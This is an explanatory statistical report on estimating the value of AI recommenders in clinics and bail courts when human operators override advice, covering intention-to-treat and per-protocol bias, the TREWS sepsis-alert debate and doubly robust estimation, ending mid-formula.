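# Estimating the value of an AI recommender when operators override its advice

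## The setting, the notation and a worked example

An AI recommender proposes an action for each case and leaves the decision to a person, the operator, who may follow the advice or override it. Some courts use such systems when they set bail, and some clinics use them to check diagnoses and prescriptions. The value of the advice is measured by outcomes, such as how many patients recover or how many defendants return to court. Overrides make this value hard to estimate because outcomes depend on what the operators did, which is often not what the AI advised. Operators may also have had good reasons for overriding the advice, and those reasons are seldom recorded.

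Medicine has a similar problem. Patients do not always take the treatments their doctors prescribe, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate a treatment's effect from data that include these departures. These methods partly apply to AI advice. The main difference is that an operator who overrides the advice is usually a professional handling the case directly, and may be right to override it.

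### A clinic and a courtroom

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a treatment adviser called AI Consult in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who do much of the country's primary care, type their findings into an electronic medical record. A language model (a 2025 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o) receives no information about the patient beyond these entries. It returns guidance on diagnosis and treatment, with a green, yellow or red signal for how serious a problem it detects. The officer can accept the guidance, modify it or disregard it. Experts reviewed 1,000 consultations that had set off a red alert. Officers had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of them, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

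*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either requires an arrested person to deposit cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the chance that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the score into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The judge can override the recommendation, and may have noticed something at the hearing that the formula doesn't use.

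### Notation

The same six quantities describe both cases.

| Symbol | Term | In the clinic | In the courtroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Advice | Treatment that AI Consult proposes | Cash bail or signature bond, by formula |
| Z | Display | 1 if the officer has AI Consult, 0 if not | 1 if the judge receives the recommendation, 0 if not |
| A | Action | Treatment the officer gives | Bail decision the judge makes |
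| X | Record | Entries in the medical record | Age, charges, convictions, risk scores |
| U | Private information | For example, a sign the officer saw and did not type | For example, how the person behaved at the hearing |
| Y | Outcome | Whether treatment works | Whether the person returns to court and stays out of trouble |

Higher values of Y are better throughout this report. Notation varies between papers. Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, use A for the advice and D for the decision, so their formulas need translating into the notation used here.

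An override is an action that differs from advice the operator has seen, so it requires Z = 1. Disagreement also includes cases where the operator has not seen the advice. According to the counts in the 2024 preprint of the Dane County bail study, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where the judge had received it, and those are overrides. It also differed in 284 of the 943 cases where the judge had not received it, which are disagreements but not overrides. An informed override is one that depends on private information related to the outcome. If a judge departs from the formula because of fatigue or a general dislike of formulas, the override is not informed.

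With two possible actions, each case also has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the operator acts (treats, for example) and Y(0) if not. We never observe both for the same case. The operator's action has two potential values too. A(1) is what the operator would do with the advice displayed, and A(0) is what the same operator would do without it. The recorded outcome is Y(A(Z)).

Writing Y(1) and Y(0) without Z assumes that displaying the advice changes the outcome only by changing the action. Ben-Michael and colleagues protected this assumption by keeping arrested people unaware of whether the judge had the recommendation. It could fail if a judge announced the score in court, since a person who hears that they are high-risk might behave differently whatever the bail decision.

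Many cases call for several decisions in a row. At a first visit one rule might give an antibiotic to feverish children with a positive test, and three days later another rule might change the drug for those who still have a fever. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of such rules, one per stage, each turning the case's history so far into an action. Spicker, Wallace and Yi (2024), in *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regime Estimation in the Presence of Nonadherence*, who devised a correction for patients who do not take what doctors prescribe, write the history at stage *j* as

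$$H_j = (X_1, A_1, X_2, \ldots, A_{j-1}, X_j)$$

and the regime as $d = (d_1, \ldots, d_K)$. A recommender that advises at every stage is a regime in this sense, with advice $R_j = d_j(H_j)$. The history contains past actions, so an override at the first visit changes the input to the advice at the second.

The value of a regime $d$ is $V(d) = E[Y^d]$, where $Y^d$ is the outcome a case would have if every action in it followed $d$, and the average is over the whole population of cases. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines an optimal regime as one whose value no other regime in the class under consideration exceeds. Value can also be defined for ways of deciding that are not rules based only on the recorded data. For example, the value of letting an operator decide is the average outcome that would result, even if the operator uses private information.

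One more quantity does most of the work in choosing a rule. The contrast is the difference in expected outcome between acting and not acting, for a given history. With a single decision it is $C(h) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid H = h]$. Where it is positive, acting is better on average, and an optimal rule acts. (At the earlier stages of a longer regime, the contrast compares the two actions on the supposition that the best available actions follow.)

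### Three values and the decisions that need them

"What is the AI's advice worth?" has more than one answer, because there are three ways of deciding to compare.

When operators work alone, the AI displays nothing and the average outcome is $E[Y(A(0))]$. The followed value, $E[Y(R)]$, is the average outcome if the advice were always followed. The deployed value, $E[Y(A(1))]$, is the average outcome when operators see the advice and may override it. Ben-Michael and colleagues study the same three systems, which they call human-alone, AI-alone and human-with-AI, but score each by its rate of wrong decisions instead of its average outcome.

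An organization deciding whether to adopt the tool needs to compare the deployed value with the value of operators alone. Its operators will override some of the advice, so the value under perfect obedience is not relevant to the decision. The Kenyan trial made this comparison. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and in 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for officer and facility, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with a modest benefit and with none. Agweyu and colleagues state that they measured effectiveness in routine care, where officers were free to ignore the system, rather than efficacy under enforced use, so their result does not establish the followed value.

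If the organization plans to automate the decision and remove the operator, it will get the followed value, and it should compare that with the deployed value it would give up.

The case for training operators to comply also depends on the gap between followed and deployed value, although the operators stay. Training pushes the deployed value towards the followed value, which is an improvement only if the followed value is higher. Spicker and colleagues make the corresponding point that one has to estimate what a treatment itself achieves to know whether better adherence among patients is worth pursuing. An intention-to-treat analysis, which considers only what patients were prescribed, estimates the effect of prescribing at the study's rate of adherence. That estimate suits a health service that controls only what its doctors prescribe, but is of little help to one that hopes to change whether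 patients follow their prescriptions.

### The running example

In this example, a group of patients have identical records. The AI's only input is the record, so it recommends treatment for all of them. A quarter of the patients have a sign that operators can see at the bedside but that isn't in the record. Treatment harms the patients with this sign and helps the rest. Operators are shown the AI's advice for a random half of the group, and they treat nobody in the other half.

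The example has two versions of what operators do where they see the advice. In the main version, they treat everyone without the sign and override the advice for 80% of patients with it. A quarter of patients have the sign, so operators override 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% of the advice. In the comparison version, they also override 20% of the advice, but at random, regardless of the sign.

| | Patients without the sign | Patients with the sign |
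|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 75% | 25% |
| Recovery without treatment | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Recovery with treatment | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Share treated, advice hidden | 0% | 0% |
| Share treated, advice displayed, informed overrides | 100% | 20% |
| Share treated, advice displayed, random overrides | 80% | 80% |

Operators alone treat nobody, so the value is the average recovery without treatment:

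0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55.

If everyone received the treatment, as the AI advises, the followed value would be

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65.

The contrast for the whole record is thus 0.65 − 0.55 = +0.10. The AI's advice is correct given the record, because no rule that uses the record alone can do better for these patients than treating them all.

For the deployed value with informed overrides, it helps to count heads. Suppose operators see the advice for 500 patients. Of these, 375 lack the sign; operators treat them all and 300 recover. The other 125 have the sign. Operators leave 100 of them untreated, of whom 40 recover, and treat the remaining 25, of whom 5 recover. That makes 345 recoveries in 500, a deployed value of 0.69. With random overrides, 80% of patients get the treatment whatever their condition and 20% do not, so the deployed value is

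0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.63.

| Way of deciding | Informed overrides | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Advice always followed | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Advice displayed, overrides allowed | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The tool is worth adopting in both versions, since 0.69 and 0.63 both exceed 0.55, but the versions have opposite implications for automation and training. With random overrides, full compliance would raise recovery from 0.63 to 0.65. With informed overrides, it would lower recovery from 0.69 to 0.65, and a training programme that halved the overrides evenly across patients would lower it to 0.67. The override rate is 20% in both versions, so a manager cannot tell from the rate alone which kind of operator they employ.

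The versions differ in which patients the overrides affect. When the advice is to treat, the deployed value equals the followed value minus the share of patients overridden times the average contrast among those patients. Informed overrides affect patients whose contrast is −0.20, so they raise the value by 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Random overrides affect a cross-section of the group, whose average contrast is +0.10, so they lower the value by 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Treating every patient who lacks the sign and nobody else would give a value of 0.70, so the operators in the main version are already close to the best that anyone could do with both sources of information.

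Both versions are plausible. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined judges who override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance, while the other 10% did better. An average over such a group would describe few of its members well.

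### The three standard assumptions

The table of values uses both potential outcomes for every type of patient, but an analyst has only records, displays, actions, and one outcome per patient. A value is identifiable if the assumptions and the distribution of the data together determine it uniquely. In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2024) give three conditions under which data on non-randomized actions can stand in for an experiment. These conditions hold by design in an ideal randomized experiment. Elsewhere the analyst has to assume them, and Hernán and Robins call them "often heroic".

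**No unmeasured confounding.** Among cases with the same history, the action carries no further information about how the case would turn out under either action. In symbols, A is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) given H. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) explains more generally that the condition can fail when an unmeasured factor affects both the choice of treatment and the later outcome. Hernán and Robins give the example of surgeons who give heart transplants mainly to the sickest patients, so that recipients may die more often than other patients even though the operation saves lives. In the running example, the bedside sign corresponds to severity. With informed overrides, every untreated patient in the displayed half has the sign, and 0.40 of them recover, whereas 0.55 of the whole group would recover untreated, so the assumption fails. With random overrides, the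 untreated patients are representative of the group and 0.55 of them recover, so the assumption holds.

**One version of each action.** All cases labelled "treated" in the data must have received the same intervention, or near enough that the differences do not affect the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the requirement as one well-defined intervention per action label. For AI advice, this means, among other things, that a treatment given because the AI recommended it must be the same as one given unprompted. The requirement is hard to meet in the Kenyan data, where officers partly followed the advice in more than half of the reviewed consultations. An analyst who has to code each of these as "followed" or "overrode" will put different treatments under one label. The assumption, as usually stated, also requires that the action in one case not affect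 the outcome in another. Wang and Tom mention that this can fail for vaccination against an infectious disease, since one person's vaccine also protects the neighbours.

**Positivity.** For every history that occurs, each action must have some chance of occurring, that is, $0 < P(A = 1 \mid H) < 1$. Otherwise, for some histories the data contain no example of one of the actions, and the analyst has to extrapolate with a model. The example satisfies the condition when the analyst pools the two halves, because operators treat 80% of patients where they see the advice and none where they do not, or 40% overall. The hidden half alone violates it. To evaluate one particular regime, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the actions that regime would take have some chance of occurring. Estimating the followed value here therefore requires treated patients but not untreated ones.

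When a case has several stages, all three conditions must hold at each stage, given the history up to that point. Private information can therefore violate them more than once. For example, an officer who notices a sign on Monday but doesn't type it in may act on it then and again on Thursday.

In the example, chance decides which patients have their advice shown. The two halves are therefore alike in every respect, including the bedside sign, and their average recoveries estimate 0.55 and 0.69 with no assumption about why operators act as they do. But the operator still decides who gets the treatment. In neither half did every patient receive it, so no average in the data directly estimates the followed value of 0.65. Ben-Michael and colleagues also randomized the display in their trial, and they declined to assume that the judge's decisions were free of confounding because human decisions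 often depend on factors researchers cannot observe.

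## How ignoring overrides biases the estimate

In the running example, always following the advice would gain 0.10 over operators alone. No average in the data gives this figure directly, so an analyst has to estimate it by comparing the groups that exist. Statisticians have three simple ways to do this, developed for trials in which some patients skip their medicine.

An intention-to-treat analysis compares cases by the advice displayed, whatever the operators then did. A per-protocol analysis keeps only the cases where operators followed the advice. An as-treated analysis sorts cases by the action taken, regardless of the advice.

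### Three analyses of the same patients

Suppose the data cover 1,000 patients, 500 in each half, and overrides are informed. The intention-to-treat estimate is the deployed value minus the value of operators alone, which is 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14.

For the per-protocol estimate, the analyst drops the 100 patients whose operators overrode the advice. Of the remaining 400 in the displayed half, 305 recover, a rate of 0.7625. The analyst keeps every patient in the hidden half, because their operators saw no advice to override. The estimate is 0.7625 − 0.55 = 0.2125.

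The as-treated analysis has the same 400 treated patients. Its untreated group combines the 100 overridden patients, of whom 40 recover, with the 500 patients in the hidden half, of whom 275 recover. The untreated recovery rate is therefore 315/600, or 0.525, and the estimate is 0.2375.

| Analysis | Groups compared | Informed overrides | Random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | Advice displayed, advice hidden | 0.14 | 0.08 |
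| Per-protocol | Advice followed, advice hidden | 0.2125 | 0.10 |
| As-treated | Treated, untreated | 0.2375 | 0.10 |
| True effect of always following | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The intention-to-treat figures correctly measure the gains from displaying the advice to these operators. They mislead only when someone reads them as the effect of always following the advice. When overrides are random, this reading understates the effect, as people often expect, because skipped treatments dilute it. The figure is then 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. With the informed overrides here, the same reading overstates the effect. The display changes the treatment of 400 patients, whom statisticians call compliers, and only 25 of them have the bedside sign. Treatment raises recovery among these 400 by 0.175 on average, so the figure is 0.80 × 0.175 = 0.14.

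The per-protocol and as-treated estimates start from the same 0.175 and add a second error, because the treated patients were healthier to begin with. Without treatment, 0.5875 of them would have recovered, compared with 0.55 of the hidden half and 0.525 of everyone who went untreated. These differences of 0.0375 and 0.0625 account for the rest of the per-protocol and as-treated estimates, respectively. Spicker and colleagues judge both analyses generally inferior to intention-to-treat because they introduce confounding. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

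Many organizations show the advice to every operator and so have no hidden half. They can only compare patients whose operators followed the advice with patients whose operators overrode it. In the example with informed overrides, this comparison gives an estimate of 0.7625 − 0.40 = 0.3625, more than three times the true effect. Even if treatment changed nobody's chances, 0.5875 of the followed group and 0.40 of the overridden group would recover, and the analyst would report a benefit of 0.1875 due entirely to selection.

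### Followed and unfollowed sepsis alerts

A well-known hospital study of sepsis alerts made a comparison of this kind. Sepsis is an overwhelming reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors electronic health records and alerts clinicians to patients who may have sepsis. A clinician can then evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the alert, or leave it unanswered.

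In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a prospective study of TREWS at five hospitals in *Nature Medicine*. They analysed 6,877 patients who turned out to have sepsis and had an alert before their first antibiotics, comparing those whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with those whose clinicians did not. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

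Selection could have produced part of this gap in several ways. A clinician who already suspects sepsis is likely to confirm the alert and treat the patient quickly, and might have treated just as quickly without the alert. On a crowded ward, staff may be slow both to respond to the alert and to provide care. Frail patients and those with confusing symptoms may both take longer to evaluate and die more often. But selection can also bias the estimate against the tool. Lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, was raised in 75% of patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed, compared with 61% of the others. If clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, and the adjustment misses some of that sickness, the study understates the benefit.

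Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, set out to show how large a gap selection alone could create. They added imaginary alerts to the records of more than 650,000 emergency visits in two health systems, timing the alerts by repeated coin flips from the patient's arrival. They then put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L into a "study arm" and everyone else into a "control arm". No clinician had seen an alert, so the alerts could not have helped anyone. Yet among patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3% in the study arm and 6.4% in the control arm in one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% in the other. The gap persisted after adjustment for age, other illnesses, severity scores and the lactate level itself, but disappeared after adjustment for whether the patient had a lactate result at all. Doctors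 order the test when they suspect sepsis, so the order itself was informative, whatever the result.

The experiment proves that this kind of comparison can produce a spurious mortality gap, but not that it did so in the TREWS study, because the critics chose how the imaginary clinicians would respond. Adams, Henry and Saria (2022) made this objection in *Addressing the 'coin flip model' and the role of 'process of care'* and then checked how the real clinicians had behaved. Before the alert, clinicians had ordered a lactate test for 73.6% of the promptly confirmed patients and 64.6% of the others, a much weaker association than in the coin-flip experiment, where everyone in the study arm had a result. The difference was larger for blood cultures, which test for infection (70.1% against 51.4%). When Adams and colleagues also adjusted for these orders, time of day, patient volume and alert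 volume, the mortality difference shrank from 3.3 to 2.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 4.52).

The reply makes it less likely that selection explains the whole result, but it cannot rule out a substantial contribution. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician's level of suspicion "cannot be directly measured". Test orders are only a trace of it. Two patients may have the same orders on file while the doctor of one is already worried and the doctor of the other is not, and the adjustment treats them as alike. The blood culture figures suggest that clinicians who confirmed promptly had more often suspected infection beforehand. How much suspicion remains after the adjustment is a question about private information, and the record cannot settle it. (Both sides had commercial interests. Saria is affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, and two of the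 critics had co-founded a start-up, Healcisio.)

Even if the adjustment had worked perfectly, the study would estimate only the effect of promptly confirming an alert among sepsis patients who had an alert. It could not show how many patients a hospital saves by installing TREWS, because it included no patients treated without the system. Nemati and colleagues point out that the study did not randomly allocate patients to TREWS or no TREWS, and they call for randomized trials. The original study also called for large randomized trials to confirm its findings.

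Later accounts often drop these qualifications. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026 as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. CIDRAP's news brief, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, kept the main condition, reporting that mortality was 18% lower "when clinicians acted" on the alerts. HealthDay's *FDA approves AI sepsis tool that detects infection hours earlier than doctors* (2026) reported, citing Johns Hopkins, that the tool had already reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a journal article, describes the evidence as a multisite trial that showed reduced mortality, but *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that confounding may remain because nobody randomized the clinicians' responses. In September 2026 Bayesian Health (2026)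 announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the device.

The problem can be worse where operators follow fewer alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from another sepsis tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023. A per-protocol analysis there would rest on only those alerts, which clinicians selected for reasons mostly missing from the record. The article also reports that the model's success rate in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when evaluators used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data that already reflected clinicians' own suspicions.

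### Distorted rules in a single stage

Analysts also use such data to look for a better rule, which requires estimating the effect of acting rather than not acting for each kind of history. If they ignore overrides, they estimate the effect of displaying the advice rather than hiding it, and treat that as the effect of acting.

With uninformed overrides, the relation between the two is simple. Take a history $h$ for which the AI advises treatment. Let $p_1(h)$ be the share of these patients whom operators treat when they see the advice, and $p_0(h)$ the share they treat when they do not. In either group, the average outcome is what it would be with no treatment, plus the share treated times the true contrast $C(h)$. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

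$$E[Y \mid Z=1, h] - E[Y \mid Z=0, h] = \{p_1(h) - p_0(h)\}\, C(h).$$

The observed contrast is the true contrast times the adherence difference, $p_1 - p_0$. If advice to treat makes operators more likely to treat, this difference is positive and the observed contrast has the right sign. An analyst who only has to choose between treating and not treating will then choose correctly, given enough data. A small adherence difference shrinks the observed contrast, so the analyst may need a lot of data. The sign is wrong only if the advice makes operators more likely to do the opposite of what is advised.

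Informed overrides remove this protection. Suppose 60% of the patients in the running example had the bedside sign instead of 25%, with everything else unchanged. Treating everyone would now lower recovery by 0.04, since 0.40 × 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.20 = −0.04. But operators who see the advice still treat all the patients without the sign and only a fifth of those with it, so showing the advice raises recovery by 0.40 × 0.20 − 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.056. An analyst who concluded from this gain that the treatment suits such patients, and automated it, would lower recovery.

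Even when overrides are uninformed, the size of the observed contrast is unreliable. This matters when there are more than two options, or when there is not enough of a treatment for everyone who would benefit. For example, a clinic's AI might suggest either injections or tablets for the same complaint, and officers might follow its suggestion of tablets far more often.

| | Injections | Tablets |
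|---|---|---|
| True effect on recovery | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Adherence difference | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Observed effect of the advice | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The injections work better, but the tablets come out ahead. An analyst who ranks treatments by the observed figures will recommend the weaker one.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the clinic can change. If it can't change how often officers follow each suggestion, the observed ranking is the right one for choosing what to suggest, because advising tablets will produce 12 extra recoveries per 100 patients and advising injections will produce 8. If the clinic can train its officers or make injections easier to give, the true effects matter. With the adherence difference for tablets still at 0.80, injections are the better suggestion once their adherence difference passes 0.60, because 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. With full adherence to both, advising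 injections would produce 20 extra recoveries per 100 patients and advising tablets would produce 15.

As Spicker and colleagues note, the usual defence of intention-to-treat also depends on adherence being the same in the wider population as in the study. An organization using an AI recommender can often change how it displays the advice and trains its operators, so it has less reason to treat the override rate as fixed.

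The same distortion can make a treatment seem to work better for some patients than for others. Suppose a treatment adds 0.20 to everyone's chance of recovery, but the adherence difference is 0.90 for younger patients and 0.50 for older ones. The observed contrasts are then 0.18 and 0.10. If supply is limited, a rule learned from these figures gives the treatment to younger patients first, although both groups benefit equally.

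### A wrong history at the second stage

With several decision stages, an unrecorded override can also corrupt the history that later decisions depend on. For example, an officer might click "accept" to clear an alert and then not give the drug, or a doctor might order a drug that no nurse administers. The log then lists a treatment that the patient never received.

Spicker and colleagues distinguish the treatment a doctor prescribes, the treatment the patient takes, and the treatment the patient later reports. Any of these may end up in the data. In their example, the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study, researchers began collecting information on adherence only in 1996, ten years after the HIV drug zidovudine became available. In a single-stage analysis, an analyst who uses prescriptions still estimates the effect of prescribing. Using reports doesn't give a similarly meaningful estimate, because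 the treatment actually taken influences both the report and the outcome, and an analyst who lacks data on it cannot adjust for it. In one of their two-stage simulations, at most 15% of reports were wrong for any type of patient, yet the mean squared error in estimating how the first treatment's effect varied between patients was 7 to 15 times as large as with the true treatments.

A wrong history can reverse the sign of a contrast, even when overrides are uninformed. Suppose that a second treatment builds on the first: it adds 0.20 to the chance of recovery for patients who had the first treatment, and subtracts 0.10 for those who did not. The best rule is to give it only to patients who had the first. Suppose also that the log is accurate about the second treatment, but that a share $s$ of the patients whom it lists as having had the first treatment in fact skipped it. If operators choose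 whom to give the second treatment without regard to who skipped, its apparent effect among all the patients listed as treated is

$$(1-s) \times 0.20 - s \times 0.10 = 0.20 - 0.30\,s.$$

When nobody skips, the analyst finds the true gain of 0.20. When half skip, the apparent gain is 0.05. When more than two thirds skip, the apparent gain is negative, and the analyst concludes that the second treatment harms patients who have had the first.

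If three quarters of the patients listed as treated skip the first treatment and nobody can find out which ones, the learned rule is again the better policy, because giving the second treatment to the whole group would lower recovery by 0.025. But the rule is wrong for the quarter who did take the first treatment, since the second would raise their recovery by 0.20. With an accurate record, the clinic could give the second treatment to just those patients and raise recovery in the listed group by 0.05. If adherence later improves, a recommender that keeps the old rule will withhold the second treatment from more and more patients who need it.

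The error then carries over to earlier stages, because analysts usually estimate a regime from the last stage to the first, a procedure called backward induction. Once they have a rule for the second stage, they adjust each patient's outcome to what it would have been under that rule. They then use the adjusted outcomes to judge the first treatment, so that it gets credit for the benefits it makes possible later.

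Suppose that the first treatment has side effects that lower recovery by 0.05 when used alone. It is still worth giving if the second treatment follows, since −0.05 + 0.20 = 0.15. But with three quarters of patients skipping recommended treatments, the analyst has already decided to withhold the second treatment, and so credits the first only with the harm from its side effects, diluted to 0.25 × (−0.05) = −0.0125. The analyst therefore advises against the first treatment too, and the clinic gives up a pair of treatments that would together have raised recovery by 0.15.

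## Doubly robust estimation of a rule's value from logged decisions

The simple comparisons fail partly because patients whose operators follow the advice differ from other patients. An analyst can adjust for those differences if the record includes them. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, a scoping review, describes one way to set up the problem. The analyst treats a case's outcome under a rule as observed if the logged action matches the rule's choice, and as missing otherwise.

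*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) compares two common ways to handle the missing outcomes. The first builds an outcome model, which predicts from the record how each case would turn out under the rule, and averages the predictions. The second uses only the cases where the operator's decision matched the rule's, and weights each by 1 divided by the probability of a match. If operators follow the advice for 80% of patients with a given history, each of those patients counts 1/0.80 = 1.25 times, to make up for the 20% whose outcomes under the advice are missing. The first method is biased if the predictions are wrong, and the second if the probabilities are. The second is also erratic when the probabilities are small, because a few patients then get very large weights.

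### The estimator, term by term

The augmented inverse probability weighted estimator combines the two methods. Let $M_i = 1$ if the logged action in case $i$ matches the rule $d$, and 0 if it does not. Let $\hat m(H_i)$ be the outcome that a model predicts under the rule, and $\hat e(H_i)$ the modelled probability of a match, both given the history. The estimated value is

$$\hat V(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m(H_i) + \frac{M_i}{\hat e(H_i)}\{Y_i - \hat m(H_i)\}\right].$$

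Every case contributes its prediction. A case that matches also contributes a correction, equal to the prediction's error divided by the probability of a match. Dividing by that probability makes the correction also represent similar cases that did not match, whose prediction errors are unobserved.

Suppose that the rule is to treat, the model predicts recovery with probability 0.60, and operators treat such patients with probability 0.80. A patient who gets the treatment and recovers contributes

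$$0.60 + \frac{1 - 0.60}{0.80} = 1.10.$$

A treated patient who does not recover contributes 0.60 − 0.60/0.80 = −0.15, and an untreated patient contributes the prediction alone, 0.60. Individual contributions can be below 0 or above 1 because only their average is used as the estimate. Suppose the prediction is slightly too low, and 65% of these patients would recover with treatment. Of 100 patients, operators treat 80, of whom 52 recover and 28 do not. The contributions add up to 52 × 1.10 − 28 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.60 = 65, so the average is 0.65, the true recovery rate with treatment.

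The outcome model also reduces the estimate's variance. With weighting alone, the 52 patients who recover would contribute 1.25 each and the other 48 would contribute 0, which gives a variance of 0.39 per patient. Adding the model lowers the variance to 0.285, so the analyst needs about a quarter fewer patients for the same precision.

### Why one correct model is enough

For a given history, let $e$ be the true probability of a match and $m$ the true average outcome under the rule. Over many cases with this history, the average contribution is

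$$\hat m + \frac{e}{\hat e}\,(m - \hat m).$$

This step relies on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which makes $m$ the same for cases that match and cases that do not. Subtracting $m$ gives the bias:

$$\text{bias} = \left(1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\right)(\hat m - m).$$

The first factor is the error in the probability model and the second is the error in the outcome model. If either is zero, the bias is zero, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. For example, if the analyst models a true probability of 0.8 as 0.5 and a true mean of 0.65 as 0.55, the bias is (1 − 0.8/0.5) × (0.55 − 0.65) = 0.06.

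| Method | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Weighting alone | 1.04 | +0.39 |
| Both, with both models wrong | 0.71 | +0.06 |
| Both, with the probability right | 0.65 | 0 |
| Both, with the predicted outcome right | 0.65 | 0 |

Dudík and colleagues derive the same product for a whole population, where the bias is the average of that product over all histories. The estimate is therefore also correct if the outcome model is right for some patients and the probability model is right for all the others. But when both models are wrong for the same patients, the combined estimate is worse than the outcome model alone whenever the true probability is more than twice the modelled one. If the analyst had modelled the probability of 0.8 as 0.3, the bias would have been 0.17.

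Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator on nine public datasets in which the right answer for every example is known. For each example, they hid the result of every action except one chosen at random, and they repeated this 500 times per dataset. Predictions from a linear model alone were badly biased. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The test was favourable because the experimenters had set the choice probabilities themselves, whereas an analyst of operators' decisions has to estimate them.

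### Deployed value or followed value

The formula works for any choice that varies among cases with the same history. An AI recommender involves two such choices: whether to display the advice and what the operator then does.

To estimate the deployed value, the analyst takes "display the advice" as the rule, so that $M = Z$. In the running example the display is random, so the probability of display is exactly 0.5. The estimate is then unbiased even if the outcome model predicts poorly, whatever the operators' reasons for overriding. If the model predicted a recovery rate of 0.30 for everyone, the correction would add 0.39 on average, and the estimate would still average 0.69. The rule can also be selective, for instance displaying advice about children and hiding it for adults.

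To estimate the followed value, the analyst takes "do what the AI advises" as the rule, so that $M = 1$ when $A = R$. The probability model then has to describe the operators' choices. Software that picks advertisements for a website can log the probability of each pick, which Dudík and colleagues call perfect logging, but an operator's log contains only the action.

Even with a good model of the operators, the estimate can be wrong if they act on private information. All the patients in the example have the same record, so the best available outcome model predicts the average recovery rate of treated patients. With random overrides that rate is 0.65, the true followed value. With informed overrides it is 0.7625, the inflated rate from the per-protocol analysis. The best probability model gives everyone the pooled treatment rate of 0.40. The corrections then average zero, so the estimate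 stays at 0.7625, which is 0.1125 too high even though both models describe the recorded data perfectly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou (2023) takes a third approach, which calculates the deployed value from how often operators take each action when they see the advice and the average outcome of each action. These two parts can be recombined to predict the value of advice that operators have not yet seen in similar cases. Most recommenders give the same advice whenever the record is the same, so the log contains no direct comparison between different advice for similar patients. However, operators' actions do vary, and the analyst can learn the outcomes of the actions from that variation. The analyst then has to extrapolate only the operators' response to new advice.

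However, estimating even the deployed value now requires assuming that operators have no private information, which Zhou acknowledges may fail. When overrides reflect private information, combining the treatment rate where operators see the advice with the recovery rates from the as-treated analysis gives 0.80 × 0.7625 + 0.20 × 0.525 = 0.715, while the true value is 0.69. If the display was randomized, an analyst can get the correct value by weighting on the display directly.

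### Several stages

When each case involves several decisions, weighting alone uses only the cases whose decisions all match the rule. Each of these cases is weighted by one over the product of the probabilities of those decisions. A patient whose operators follow the advice twice, with probability 0.80 each time, has a weight of 1/0.64, or about 1.56.

Zhang, Tsiatis and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of optimal dynamic treatment regimes for sequential treatment decisions*, proposed using the augmented estimator to search for the best regime. Its multi-stage form also makes use of cases that match for only part of the way. Let $\hat Q_j$ be the predicted final outcome, given the history up to stage $j$, if the rule is followed from that stage on. Let $\bar w_j$ be the weight up to stage $j$, which drops to zero at the first departure from the rule and stays there. With $\hat Q_{K+1}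 = Y$, each case contributes

$$\hat Q_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar w_j\,(\hat Q_{j+1} - \hat Q_j).$$

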